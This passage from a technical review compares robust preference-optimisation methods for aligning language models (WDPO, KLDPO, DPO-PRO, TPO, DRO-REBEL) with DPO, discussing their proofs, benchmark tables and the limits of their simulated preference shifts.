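In that test, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on the same collection of emotional texts. They labelled the pairs with α = 0.1, which put nearly all the weight on fear, and evaluated the models at other values of α. They also tried a geometric blend, $r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$. Plain DPO did best when the test blend was close to the training blend, but deteriorated significantly as the test blend moved towards anger. WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable across the range and beat DPO under shift. A developer who knows that preferences will stay the same therefore has little reason to use either method.

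Their second test used ArmoRM, a public reward model that scores answers on 19 separate qualities. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on equal blends of two qualities and tested it on five scores, some of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores in all three training set-ups. In one set-up, the five scores included the two training qualities, correctness and helpfulness. Robustness to a shift shouldn't help on qualities that the training labels already reward, so part of the robust methods' advantage probably comes from better training in general.

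The third test moves from preferences to general ability. The team trained Llama models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled and ran a set of public benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests precise formatting instructions, and a set of hard mathematics problems. Jian and Yang later ran the same benchmarks on the same Llama models, also with ArmoRM labels but with different prompts and a single pass over the data. The KLDPO column shows the setting with the highest IFEval score for each model:

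| Model and benchmark | DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 48% | 56% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 55% | 74% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 62% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 8% | 8% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 8% | 19% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 3% | 22% | 19.5% |

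On the 8B model, plain DPO in the later study matches KLDPO in the earlier one. The 3% in mathematics suggests that the earlier DPO run damaged the model, so much of KLDPO's lead there may come from a weak baseline. KLDPO may still be safer if it prevents that kind of damage, but that wouldn't mean it handles new preferences better.

### How much data robustness needs

For a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that WDPO's parameters approach their ideal values at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 4 times as many pairs for DPO and 16 times as many for WDPO. KLDPO has the same rate as WDPO.

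Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in the proofs. The key bound holds for a policy chosen independently of the data, but the proofs apply it to the policy that training selected for its fit to those data. Sahu and Wells supply the missing argument and show that, under further technical conditions, both methods can reach the same rate in $n$ as DPO. The slow rate may therefore come from the original proofs rather than from robustness itself.

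Neither proof shows how well the policy will serve new users. The "ideal values" minimise the worst loss over the chosen set, so if the trainer picks the wrong set, training converges on the wrong policy.

### Doubting only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that guarding against every possible change makes training too cautious. They reason that developers can see and control their prompts and answers, but that more data won't remove the disagreement and inconsistency in human labels. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the labels. This suits a developer whose users ask familiar questions but have uncertain tastes, but not one moving a summariser from Reddit to news, where the prompts change.

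DPO-PRO needs an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first answer in a pair. The adversary may change that share to any $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho,$$

so it can move $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, always against whichever answer the model currently favours. If $q$ is 80% and ρ is 0.1, the adversary can lower the share to 67%. With β = 0.1, plain DPO would settle at a margin of 13.9 on this pair and DPO-PRO settles at 7.2. When $q$ lies between about 35% and 65%, the adversary can take away the majority, and the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO thus learns strong preferences only from pairs on which people mostly agree.

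If $q$ is 0 or 1, the adversary can't change it and the loss is identical to DPO's. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so on them DPO-PRO is the same as DPO unless the trainer collects repeated judgements, estimates $q$ from a reward model's scores, or replaces each label of 1 with something like 0.95.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini. A reward model supplied the true $q$, and they blended it with its opposite, so that a share α of the preference was reversed in training but not in the test. The table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen one:

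| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Dr.DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation to noise in the training pairs, with a setting for how reliable the trainer believes the pairs are. It is meant more for bad data than for new users. Kim and colleagues say DPO-PRO beats both baselines on reward-model scores at every noise level, but in their own figures it is behind both at α = 0.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO led only at α = 0.6.

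DPO-PRO does well at α = 0.6 because it learns almost nothing from misleading labels, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. If 90% of people truly prefer an answer, the blended share is 42%, so the training data favour the worse answer. Every blended share lies between 40% and 60%, and with ρ = 0.1 the best DPO-PRO margin on every such pair is zero. The SFT model might have done just as well, but the comparison doesn't include it.

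In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a public-health programme that phones expectant mothers in India. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% at α = 0.3, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Reversing 30% of the preference should not nearly double a model's win rate, so the scores probably vary a lot from run to run.

### Three shifts at once

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, sets separate limits on changes in the mix of groups, the prompts, and the labels.

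It raises the weight of groups with a high loss, as group robust preference optimization does, but only up to a fixed distance from the training mix. It also moves each prompt's embedding a small distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and trains on the result. The moved embedding need not correspond to any real text, and Jian and Yang acknowledge that this approach may miss some of the ways prompts vary. A small move may represent replacing a word with a synonym, but is unlikely to represent switching to a news article.

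For the labels, the adversary may flip up to a share ρ of them. Write $m = \beta h$ for the margin multiplied by β, and $\varphi(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$ for the DPO loss on a pair. Flipping the label changes the loss from $\varphi(m)$ to $\varphi(-m)$, and the difference between the two is exactly $m$. If the model already ranks the pair as labelled, $m$ is positive and the adversary flips as much as it can, which adds $\rho m$. If the model ranks the pair the other way, flipping would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is therefore

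$$\varphi(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

For positive $m$ its slope is $\rho - 1/(1+e^m)$, which is zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Plain DPO corresponds to ρ = 0 and has no finite target. At ρ = 0.5 or more the target is zero, because a label that may be wrong half the time carries no information.

### Two kinds of finite margin

IPO also has a finite target, but the two are on different scales. IPO's $1/(2\tau)$ is a value of $h$, whereas TPO's target is a value of $\beta h$. With β = 0.1, which Jian and Yang used throughout, the targets are:

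| Share of labels the adversary may flip | Target for βh | Target for h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 69 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 46 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 38% | 0.5 | 5 |

With a radius of ρ = 5%, TPO treats a unanimous pair as DPO would treat one with 95% agreement. IPO at τ = 0.1 has a target margin of 5, so matching it would take a radius of about 38%, nearly twice the largest value that Jian and Yang tried. Above the target, the slope of IPO's loss grows in proportion to the overshoot, but the slope of TPO's loss never exceeds ρ, so TPO is slow to correct a margin that is far too large. Jian and Yang did not train a model with IPO, so it is unknown which kind of limit copes better with changed preferences.

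For positive margins, TPO's label penalty is the same as the loss of cDPO, which did worse than DPO in the harmful-request tests. The label penalty alone is therefore unlikely to explain TPO's good results.

rDPO starts from a different assumption and reaches the opposite loss. It supposes that a known share ε of the training labels is wrong, and uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(m) - \varepsilon\,\varphi(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} \;=\; \varphi(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m,$$

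which on average equals the DPO loss on clean labels. TPO adds a multiple of the margin and rDPO subtracts one. rDPO corrects errors already in the data, which make true preferences look weaker than they are, so it pushes harder. TPO prepares for future disagreement, so it holds back. A trainer has to decide which problem the data have, because guarding against one makes the other worse.

When Jian and Yang flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels at random, rDPO did best, as this reasoning predicts. When they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high rates. A cap on confidence probably limits the harm from a badly wrong label.

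### How TPO performed

The main test measures how accurately each model's implicit reward ranks pairs under group, prompt and preference shifts, separately and combined. The group mix changes from a range of 40% to 3% to six equal shares. The prompt shift swaps at most one word for a synonym, from a list of six such as "happy" and "afraid". Under the combined shift the scores, averaged over three seeds, were:

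| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, average | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, worst group | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Llama 3.2 1B, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 82.60% | 76.40% | 87.44% | 82.61% |
| Dr.DPO | 81.27% | 75.22% | 85.51% | 79.13% |
| WDPO | 84.21% | 78.76% | 86.71% | 81.16% |
| TPO | 85.25% | 79.94% | 88.31% | 83.19% |

WDPO beats plain DPO on Qwen. On Llama, its average is 0.7 points below DPO's, but the standard deviation across seeds is 1.3 points for WDPO and 0.7 for DPO, so the two may be equal there. The advantage that Xu, Vemuri and colleagues found for WDPO did not carry over to Llama in this test. TPO clearly beats DPO on Qwen, but its lead on Llama is small. When only the preferences changed, TPO's average on Llama was 1.3 points above DPO's, but its worst-group result was level with DPO's, at 81.3% against 81.4%.

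A method designed for shift should gain more when the data shift than when they don't. Jian and Yang also tested 3-billion-parameter models, and the four models disagree on this:

| Model | TPO's lead over DPO, no shift | TPO's lead over DPO, average of four shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
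| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 points | 5.2 points |

TPO protects Qwen against shift. With Llama, TPO's lead is about as large on familiar data as under shift, so there it looks like a better training method in general.

The parts of TPO also don't each help most with the shift they were designed for. When only the preferences changed, Qwen 0.5B reached 85.0% on average and 83.0% in its worst group with just the prompt nudges, compared with 83.3% and 80.0% with just the label penalty. Nudging the prompts may work mainly as general regularisation, which would make the model less sensitive to accidents of the training set under either kind of shift.

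TPO also had more chances to find a good setting, because its search ranges allow up to 640 combinations of five settings, while β stayed at 0.1 for DPO. Jian and Yang chose among the combinations using validation data without any shift, which is fair, since a real developer wouldn't have labels from the new users. But a developer can't tell from this data how large a radius the new users will require. In Jian and Yang's tests, a moderate label radius helped and a large one hurt.

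### Regression on rewards

Sahu and Wells apply the same idea to a method that learns from the model's own answers. Their starting point is REBEL, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that replaces PPO's clipping and value network with a regression. In each round the current model writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores both. Let $h_t$ be the margin between the answers measured from the model as it stood at the start of the round. The trainer minimises

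$$\Big(\frac{h_t}{\eta} - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where η sets the size of the step. If the rewards differ by 2 and η is 0.5, the target margin for that round is 1. The loss has the same form as the reward distillation of Fisch and colleagues, but the reference moves with each round and the answers are always the model's own.

The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case value of this loss over a set of distributions around each round's data. Sahu and Wells give variants for three distance measures. The KL variant reweights examples as KLDPO does, and the Wasserstein variant adds a gradient penalty as WDPO does.

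The squared loss doesn't flatten out as the model becomes confident, which gives it a theoretical advantage over the logistic loss. With the logistic loss, confident pairs provide little information about how far the parameters should move, so the error bounds for WDPO and KLDPO contain a constant that grows exponentially. IPO also uses a squared loss and may share this advantage, although the proofs for DRO-REBEL don't cover it.

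Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tests and added one on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without further training. They report that DRO-REBEL beat earlier robust and non-robust methods on unseen blends of preferences. The method still depends on a reward model, and their analysis treats that model's errors as noise that averages to zero. But a reward model fitted to people who like fear is wrong in a consistent direction for people who like anger, and only the uncertainty set offers protection against this bias.

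### What the simulations leave out

Three of these four studies rely on the same collection of short emotional texts, and most of their models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also choose the shift and its size. Real preferences differ in many ways at once, and a real change may lie well outside any set of shifts a trainer would think to include. Training against an adversary also can't teach the model what the new users want. Preparing for flipped labels only makes it less sure of the old preference.

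Reward-model RLHF is mostly missing from these tests. The main experiments on WDPO, KLDPO, DPO-PRO and TPO compare them with DPO and its variants, but not with PPO. Kim and colleagues mention one project that applied distributionally robust optimisation to two-stage RLHF, but they don't compare DPO-PRO with it. The omission matters because a separate reward model has a practical advantage when preferences change. If a developer has one reward for fear and another for anger and learns that users have moved from one to the other, they can change α without new labels and use the new blend immediately through best-of-N sampling. A DPO or TPO model has the old blend built into its weights, so the developer would have to relabel the pairs and train again.
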